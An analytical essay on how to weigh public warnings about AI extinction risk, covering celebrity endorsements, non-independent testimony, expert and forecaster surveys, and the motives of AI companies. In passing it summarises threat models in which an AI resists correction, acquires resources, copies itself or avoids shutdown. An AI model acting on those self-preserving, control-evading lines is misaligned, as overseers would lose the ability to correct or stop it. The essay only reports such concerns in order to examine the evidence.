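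Gates and Prince Harry do poorly on most of these tests. They have no credentials in AI research, and their brief remarks contain little argument to rebut. The remaining test is how many people agree with them, and a long list of famous signatories draws attention to that number.

Goldman doubts that the number of people who agree means much on its own. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, yet someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the followers. The same is true of a rumour heard from four people who all got it from the same neighbour.

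Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that Ann warns of a danger and Bob then repeats her warning. The likelihood ratio for both warnings together is Ann's own ratio multiplied by

(chance that Bob agrees with Ann if the danger is real) / (chance that Bob agrees with Ann if it isn't)

If Bob always agrees with Ann, both chances are 1, so his agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if he agrees with her 40 per cent of the time whether she is right or wrong, because the fraction is 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls someone like Bob a *non-discriminating reflector*.

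### Five warnings or one?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99. Five famous people then give warnings, each of which would double the odds on its own (a likelihood ratio of 2). If they reached their views independently, the reader should double the odds five times, to 32 to 99, or about 24 per cent. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the reader should double the odds only once, to 2 to 99, or about 2 per cent.

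However, few people merely repeat what others say. Gates has spent his life around software, and he might have disagreed with Musk if the argument had struck him as technically absurd. Goldman accepts that a follower who can tell good sources from bad adds evidence. The follower's agreement counts as evidence if he would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. That could be because he investigated the question separately, or because he listened to the original warner's reasons and looked for flaws the warner had missed.

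Suppose each of the four followers checks the original warning separately and endorses it 60 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 40 per cent if it isn't. Each endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

| The five warnings | Combined likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent warnings | 32 | 24% |
| One warning and four people who checked it | 10.1 | 9% |
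| One warning and four copies | 2 | 2% |

The figures are invented, and it is hard to tell which row a real group belongs in. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without contrary evidence, people may assume that experts' opinions are independent and count them. Goldman replied that this is a poor assumption, because people who work on the same subject are so often influenced by the same third person.

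It would be especially unwise to assume that the famous AI warnings are independent of each other. Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek wrote the 2014 article with Hawking. Tegmark is also president of the institute that organized the 2025 statement, and Russell and Wilczek both signed it. A reader who counts the article and the statement as separate warnings is partly counting the same people twice. The three men may well have reconsidered the evidence in the 11 years between the two, but their names alone don't show that. Similarly, five columnists who reassure readers by relying on Yann LeCun's opinion that the fears are ridiculous add little to the evidence LeCun gave.

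### What a celebrity can add

A celebrity can get people's attention. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter listed coverage of the October statement in the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post. Attention is useful if it leads people to examine the argument, but they may focus on the celebrity instead. Popular Science, for example, reminded its readers that Hawking was also afraid of predatory aliens.

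Famous people can also report what AI insiders say in private. An actor who has had dinner with the head of an AI company needs no knowledge of computing to repeat what he heard. Goldman compares judging experts to judging eyewitnesses, where a juror can ask whether the witness was at the scene and how well he could see. A reader can likewise ask who made the reported statement, when, and in what words. Musk's remark about DeepMind and Beall's about bunkers are too vague for a reader to answer these questions. A precise report would be better evidence of what insiders believe, but it wouldn't show whether they have good reasons.

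A well-known name can also make a view respectable. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* says it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, which means that people know others share their view and know that the others know it too. This could matter a good deal, because people are more willing to warn of a danger once somebody else has. Prince Harry's signature adds no new evidence itself, but it might encourage a worried engineer to give a warning that does.

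However, a view can become respectable without becoming better supported. Meredith Whittaker of Signal told MIT Technology Review that "Ghost stories are contagious". We can't tell from the number of signatures whether specialists are finally saying what they know or celebrities are copying one another, because the number will grow either way. When the institute's page showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them had come from a petition by another group, Ekō.

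A catastrophe doesn't become more likely because a celebrity believes in it, and fame doesn't help anyone judge how soon superintelligence might arrive or whether a method of controlling it would work.

### Who should decide which risks to take?

The October statement calls for scientific consensus and public support, but only the first is a matter for scientists. Specialists may be able to estimate how likely a danger is and whether a precaution would work, but they have no special authority on how much danger is acceptable in return for new medicines, or on whether a few companies may expose everyone else to it. In the flood example, forecasters supplied the probabilities, and residents decided which mistakes would be worse.

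Some of the people closest to the technology agree. Bengio said when he signed that the public needs a much stronger say in decisions about its future. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that developers had never asked humanity whether it was happy with what they were doing. On this view, Robinson's experience as UN human rights chief is relevant even if she has never trained an AI model. Fry and Prince Harry have the same right as anyone else to object to risks others impose on them, but their fame gives them no extra moral authority.

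People who think the extinction warnings are a distraction use the same argument. The linguist Emily Bender told Prospect that countering the power of technology companies takes many kinds of expertise. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that regulations built around a "future fantasy" would neglect existing technology. If AI specialists have no special right to decide which risks are acceptable, the same is true of deciding which risks governments should discuss first.

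Signatures are a poor measure of public support, because only people who agree with a petition sign it. A poll is better, and the institute published one with the statement. It found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because people who don't support the status quo may be undecided or may object to something else about it.

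Copying someone else's opinion matters much less for consent than for evidence. Someone who opposes superintelligence only because Stephen Fry does adds no evidence about the danger, but their vote still counts in full. Voters do need reasonably accurate facts, though. A person might accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in exchange for cures for several diseases but refuse a 10 per cent chance, and they can't use moral principles to work out which figure is closer to the truth.

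## Who is informed about AI risk, and do the informed agree?

Voters who want to know whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is closer to 1 per cent or 10 per cent have to ask people who know more than they do. The work of people who build AI models covers only part of that question, although they are the obvious people to ask.

### Four claims in one

Anyone who predicts that AI will kill everybody is making several claims, each about a different subject.

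| Step | What would have to happen | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI far surpasses people at research, planning and persuasion | Machine-learning researchers and people who test AI models |
| Loss of control | AI systems pursue aims nobody intended, and people can't correct them | Alignment researchers and computer-security specialists |
| Deployment | The systems get access to laboratories, weapons or vital networks | Specialists in biology, weapons and infrastructure, and the managers and officials who grant access |
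| Social response | Governments and companies fail to stop the damage in time | Political scientists, historians and emergency planners |

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument for a loss of control. People can't specify exactly what they want an AI to do. Whatever its aim, staying switched on and gathering resources would help the AI achieve it. If it could also improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people, it could resist their attempts to correct it. Most of this argument belongs in the first two rows of the table. A reader who accepts all of it still needs to know how people would die and why nobody would prevent it.

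Specialists disagree even about the first row. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who were split over whether AI that builds better AI would set off an explosive rise in capability.

The third row requires knowledge that AI researchers seldom have. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), researchers at the think tank RAND concluded that AI can't currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if armed forces made AI part of the decision chain. Someone who trains language models has no particular reason to know how those safeguards work. Coxon himself wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity.

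Modest disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the overall risk. Suppose a worried person gives the four steps chances of 80, 60, 60 and 70 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent. A sceptic who halves every figure gets 1.3 per cent, a sixteenth as much.

Some sceptics object that the argument for extinction depends on a long chain of steps. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote the objection that a failure at any point "would negate the apocalypse". They reply that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it gets more sophisticated, but this doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is that there is more than one chain. Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus, as a separate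 route to extinction. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in only one route will underestimate the total risk.

### Can anyone have a feel for the whole question?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders. They worked together to find out where they disagreed, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. They concluded that a person's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the same signs to precede the same outcomes, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

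Experienced nurses on wards for premature babies meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby has an infection before the blood test shows it, because they have seen many such babies and soon learned which ones were ill. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't meet these conditions. They may feel as confident as the nurses, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

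An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs may well reliably sense which one is about to fail. A security specialist quickly finds out whether an attack has worked. Historians and political scientists have fewer cases to learn from and get slower feedback. Nobody has any feedback on how a superintelligence behaves or how governments would respond to one, so no one can have a trained intuition about AI risk as a whole. Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, without noticing where their skill ends. Hinton's forecast about radiologists looks like an example.

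These conditions apply to intuition, not to explicit reasoning. Bethe had never seen the atmosphere catch fire, but he could calculate why it wouldn't, and other physicists could check his work. People can likewise assess the arguments about AI step by step. But unless Hubinger shows how he reached his figure of 10 per cent, listeners have to treat it largely as an intuition. The same applies to a critic who says the chance is practically zero.

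### Do people worry more once they know the arguments?

Some researchers who dismiss the danger may never have studied the case for it. To find out, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe), surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. He emailed about 1,090 people, and roughly one in ten replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers.

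Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature and four from ordinary machine learning, and whether they agreed with nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". One of the safety ideas was *instrumental convergence*, the argument that systems with very different aims would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21 per cent had heard of it. His results show that 21 per cent is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

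The people least familiar with the safety ideas were the least worried. Of those who knew about *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. The pattern is fairly weak, though. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion.

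Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, people should become more worried when they learn the arguments, and he tested this on a small scale. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. One was by Stuart Russell, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage. The reading took less than five minutes, and a term's course might have a larger effect.

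The reverse explanation is that worried people study the subject, while people who find the first argument silly stop reading. This certainly happens. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the danger, taken before it began. The typical answer was a 40 to 60 per cent chance of extinction or something similar, compared with a median of 5 per cent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The questions weren't identical, but the event had clearly attracted people who were already alarmed.

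Philosophy has a similar pattern. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 survey of philosophers, nearly three-quarters of the specialists in philosophy of religion leaned towards believing in God, compared with about 15 per cent of philosophers in general. The specialists know the arguments best, but many of them presumably chose the subject because they already believed.

The same kind of selection could explain most of Field's result. His ten or so safety researchers came mainly from a fellowship in AI safety. Their average agreement with the statement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose they also knew instrumental convergence better than the rest by two points on Field's five-point scale, and that answers about it typically varied by 1.3 points. Those ten people alone would then produce a correlation of about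 −0.19, even if knowledge made no difference to anyone else's view.

Ordinary AI researchers have also become more concerned, which selection into safety work can't easily explain. In 2016, 47 per cent of machine-learning researchers in one survey wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68 per cent in a later survey, and by December 2024 the figure was 72 per cent in a third. The samples differ, and the researchers may have changed their minds because of what AI could do, not because of what they read about its dangers. A better way to test whether the arguments change minds would be to teach them to a random half of a large group of researchers and survey everyone again a year later.

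Until somebody runs that test, Field's survey is a reason to ask sceptics whether they know the argument they are rejecting, but it doesn't show that they would accept it if they did. The survey also found that the most worried people knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

### What 1,580 AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts asked the questions in December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face or Coxon's resignation.

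The researchers estimated the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because some people gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

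Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone within ten years, while the survey question has no deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive but no longer hold power. A researcher could therefore answer 10 per cent on the survey and still think Hubinger's figure far too high, so the result doesn't show that half the field agrees with him.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent. About 760 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and nobody knows what most of the people who did not reply think. Worried people may be more likely to reply, though *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that such surveys attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The researchers at AI Impacts think their sample contains too few people from the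 leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find participants.

Wording affects researchers' answers about timing far more than their answers about extinction. AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* that four different questions about extinction or similar outcomes produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. In the 2024 round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave 2098 as the date when machines could take over every occupation, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. Since the wording can move their dates by 56 years, they probably don't have a precise forecast in mind.

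Researchers who accept a serious chance of disaster disagree about the remedy. In the survey, 34 per cent preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34 per cent slower progress, and 29 per cent the current pace. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models.

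Most of them also worry about other risks before extinction. 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still have a different main concern.

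### Specialists against superforecasters

People who disagree in a survey might converge if they had to defend their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tested this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 specialists in AI and other dangers and 89 *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. Participants made forecasts individually, debated them in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

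| What AI might cause by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI specialists' median |
|---|---|---|
| The death of at least 10 per cent of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

After months of argument, the superforecasters and AI specialists had barely changed their estimates. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes the superforecasters' figures to superforecasters "and other experts", so its readers don't learn that the AI specialists put the probability of extinction eight times higher.

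In 2025, when many of the tournament's short-term questions had come due, the institute reviewed the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. The superforecasters had also given chances of 7 to 20 per cent to the scores that AI models reached on three standard tests, while the specialists had given 21 to 44 per cent.

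The Olympiad result alone favours the specialists by a ratio of nearly four to one. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions that had come due, including those on other subjects. People who gave high estimates of extinction were also no better or worse at the short-term questions than people who gave low ones. A reader therefore can't use this record to choose between the estimates of 0.38 and 3 per cent.

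The superforecasters' mistakes about AI count against low estimates that depend on slow progress, but capability is only the first of the four steps. If the sceptic who arrived at 1.3 per cent doubles his figure for capability from 40 to 80 per cent, his total rises to 2.5 per cent, still far below the worried person's 20.

In 2023 the institute brought together people who disagreed even more, and it published the results the next year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were worried about AI and 11, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and arguing about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

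The gap remained after eight weeks of discussion, so misunderstanding can't explain much of it. The groups also agreed fairly closely about what would happen by 2030. They differed mainly over the decades after that, and over how much weight a theoretical argument deserves against the observation that the world changes slowly and people adapt. When the institute asked about a much wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' median estimates were about 40 and 30 per cent. Many of the sceptics, then, did expect AI to be dangerous eventually.

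The participants also looked for a question whose answer would bring them closer together. The best one they found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides, so even an alarming test result in 2029 may leave most of their disagreement in place.

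The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked them when an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, so they seem to have learned from their mistakes about capability.

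The panel gave much later dates for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI arrives this century, the experts gave a median date of 2050 and the superforecasters 2047. The question was when most panellists will agree that it exists, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct a similar result. It had presented a forecast that 23 per cent of panellists would recognize rapid progress by 2030 as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, as a reader's comment on its *Introducing LEAP* records.

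### Who gets called an expert, and are the numbers worth anything?

Emily Bender, the linguist who argued that many kinds of expertise are needed, has complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to *Prospect*, journalists believe people from the AI industry whether they promise wonders or predict doom, but ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". When Hinton told *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable, Derbyshire replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could instead have asked what he knew about the later steps of the chain.

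Bender's complaint also applies to the surveys. AI Impacts asks researchers who have published machine-learning papers about the fate of humanity, but it doesn't ask virologists or historians. Including them would give a better picture, though it might raise the estimates as easily as lower them. Bender is less persuasive if she means that the media and the companies created the fear, because the AI Impacts sample consists largely of people outside the leading companies, and their median estimate was still 10 per cent. In *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (Tech Policy Lab, 2026), she argues that current AI tools have little in common with the thinking machines of fiction. Her argument is about current tools, and Coxon also said that these pose no risk of extinction.

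Carissa Véliz doubts that anyone's estimates of AI risk mean much. In a passage quoted by The Irish Times, she notes that one group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, while the superforecasters gave a far lower chance of extinction by 2100. She concludes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". She also fears that frightened people will hand power to whoever promises to keep them safe.

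Véliz's first point is a good reason to distrust any single figure, whether high or low. If we are clueless, we can't be confident that the chance is 0.38 per cent either. She still thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but their accuracy in the tournament is little reason to prefer their forecasts on this question. Her second point may be true, but it is about how people react to a forecast, not whether the forecast is accurate.

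Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that Tetlock's method of setting a deadline and waiting doesn't suit forecasts of extinction. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters that people will be able to check, such as AI causing a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050.

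*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models a question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Their answers put the risk at about 10 per cent, twice the median of 5 per cent among the survey's human respondents. But the models learned from text that people wrote, so their answers may partly repeat human opinions and don't necessarily add independent ones.

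### When informed people differ tenfold

Many of the differences shrink when we account for what each person was asked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so this result is less alarming than it first sounds beside the others. In a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

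| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| 272 experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | 2036 | Over 10% |
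| Three Nordic professors | AI causes extinction or permanent loss of control | 2050 | 60–80% |

The two groups in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* answered the same question and ended at 20 and 0.12 per cent. A layperson who thinks each group equally likely to be right should take the ordinary average, which is about 10 per cent. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the two groups' odds and take the square root, which keeps one very high figure from dominating and gives 1.7 per cent. The choice of average changes the answer sixfold. The institute picked the two groups because they disagreed, so neither result is an estimate of what informed people in general believe.

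The layperson may not need a precise answer to decide what to support. Of the two invented precautions described earlier, inspections are worthwhile if the risk is above 1 per cent, and a halt to research only if it is above 20. To reject the inspections, he would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that the sceptical group is right. The halt would not be worthwhile even if he were certain that the worried group is right, because that group's median only just reaches 20 per cent. Whom he believes matters most for precautions with thresholds in between. One with a threshold of 5 per cent is worthwhile if he gives the worried group at least about a one in four chance of being right.

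## Does a warner's interest in the outcome discredit the warning?

A layperson who can't tell which group of experts is right may look instead at who profits. That test would disqualify many people on both sides. Amodei, who warns that people could lose control of AI, runs Anthropic. A hostile opinion piece, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), puts the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public. Jensen Huang, who calls predictions of armageddon irresponsible, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies need.

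### How fear could pay

The simplest accusation is that warning of danger helps sell AI. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, but Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. AI companies need investors to pay for an extremely expensive technology whose profits are uncertain, and the technology seems more worth the money if it is powerful enough to end civilization. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls this "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Its writer doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He thinks the danger also gives companies a reason to keep building, because they can argue that less scrupulous people will build AI if they don't.

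Another accusation is *regulatory capture*, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) points out that licences, limits on computing power and compliance work can cost a small developer proportionately far more than a large one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that officials who know little about a fast-changing technology ask the companies that dominate it for advice.

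David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has made this charge against Anthropic for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He accepts that losing control of a superintelligence is a legitimate worry, but says companies exaggerate it beyond the evidence.

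Regulatory capture doesn't require anyone to lie, because a sincere campaigner and a self-interested company may want the same rule. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in an old American story about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol.

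The fullest version of the case comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that companies talk about future extinction to draw attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms, and then present themselves as the only people able to control what they have made. He notes that the nuclear industry, by contrast, always played down the danger of its reactors.

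His evidence is mainly a sequence of events. European Commission documents from 2021 listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Musk and other executives signed the pause letter, but none of them paused. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement's warning in a speech, as *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) also records. Moments later she praised the American companies' voluntary rules, and she afterwards pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

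This shows that the warnings reached powerful people, but not that they caused the retreat. Governments had other reasons to want lighter rules, including fear of falling behind the United States and China. The EU's 2024 Act also kept its rules on discrimination and added duties, absent from the 2021 draft, for makers of the most powerful models. The failure to pause is ambiguous too, since a company that stops alone mostly helps its rivals. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned any of this in a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

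### Do the warnings really help the companies?

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the claim were true. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he has an interest too, but readers can check for themselves what the governor signed.

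*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts on regulatory capture, who worried mainly that companies would obtain weak regulation, none at all, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Sacks describes a different danger. In 15 of the interviews, the experts mentioned companies' power to set the agenda. That gives Kayser-Bril some support, since a company could put extinction at the top of the agenda. The interviews give less support to the idea that the industry as a whole wants strict rules.

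A particular proposal is easier to judge than a company's motives. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* describes a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would have regulators step in if a model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Zeteo treats this as permission to kill up to 50. The charge of regulatory capture depends more on who would have to prove that a model is below those limits, and how much that would cost. If only the largest developers had to, the bill would burden Anthropic more than a start-up. Sacks objects that compulsory testing before release would put every model in a queue and slow the whole industry "horribly". The queue would also delay Anthropic's products, though a rich company can better afford to wait.

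Warnings can also cost companies a lot. After Coxon resigned, politicians called for hearings and pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. Big Technology concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure. Altman then said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* reports that this put off an offering expected to raise at least $60 billion, but allows that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway. Anthropic, whose own researchers had started the alarm, still went public two months later in a record debut. The same warnings may therefore have hurt one company without noticeably hurting the other.

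In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander argues that the leaders held these fears before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Alexander says Musk also had no AI business ventures when he began warning in 2014, but Musk had already invested in DeepMind. The dates for Amodei and Altman are hard to reconcile with the theory that they invented the fear to sell a product, but they don't show why either man emphasizes it now. Altman said in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime there will be great companies".

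Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. The AI Impacts survey he cites reached too few people from the leading companies to support that comparison, but it shows that many academics with no AI company to promote are worried.

### What a motive does to the evidence

AI may be dangerous even if the company head who says so profits from fear. His motive affects only how much listeners learn from his warning. If he would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, its likelihood ratio is 1, and listeners should not change their estimate of the danger.

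Suppose 60 per cent of people who work on AI come to believe in a danger when it is real, and 30 per cent do when it isn't. Three of them warn a listener who initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real.

| Who would give this warning | Likelihood ratio | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, because warning is part of the job | 1 | 10% |
| All believers, and half of the others because it pays | 1.2 | 12% |
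| Half of the believers, and nobody else because it is costly | 2 | 18% |

In the middle row, for example, the warning is 80 per cent likely if the danger is real (the 60 per cent who believe in it, plus half of the remaining 40) and 65 per cent likely if it isn't. The figures are invented, but they show why a warning that involves a sacrifice deserves more weight and why that weight has a limit. A sacrifice is evidence that the speaker believes what he says, but it doesn't improve his judgement. In this example, even a ruinous sacrifice couldn't raise the ratio above 2 unless it also deterred believers with weaker evidence.

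The calculation also works for people who speak against their own interest. If someone in the middle row announced that there was no danger, although a warning would have benefited them, the ratio would be 20/35, or 0.57, and the listener's estimate should fall from 10 to 6 per cent.

A listener learns much less from general suspicion of a company's motives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that almost anything an AI company says about its technology sounds suspicious. When companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. If the companies called the technology safe, people would compare them to cigarette makers. A critic who would distrust a company whatever it said learns nothing from any particular statement it makes.

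### Executives and the employees who stay

A general statement by an AI executive that the technology is dangerous belongs near the top of the table. It may attract customers, investors and sympathetic regulators, and he can make it without changing anything his company does. He deserves more attention when he admits a specific fault in his own product or accepts a restriction that would hurt his company more than its rivals. Amodei's call in September to slow development is somewhere in between. It would hold back Anthropic's work, but a leading company may benefit if everyone slows down.

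Hubinger has less to gain from regulation than Amodei, and he did more than endorse Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger said Anthropic has no plan yet, which would hardly reassure a customer or shareholder. But his employer has talked about catastrophe for years, so he probably risked less than someone would at a company that punishes such talk. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint to American financial regulators in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A warning from an employee under such an agreement would be better evidence of conviction than one from an employee whose boss agrees with him.

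### What Coxon gave up

Anthropic employees don't own any of the shares in their pay until they have worked there for six months, and Coxon left after four. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon still has a financial interest in OpenAI because he owns shares in it, but that would normally discourage someone from saying that OpenAI is gambling with people's lives.

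Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares secure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, took a risk comparable to Coxon's when he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Refusing could have cost him about $2 million.

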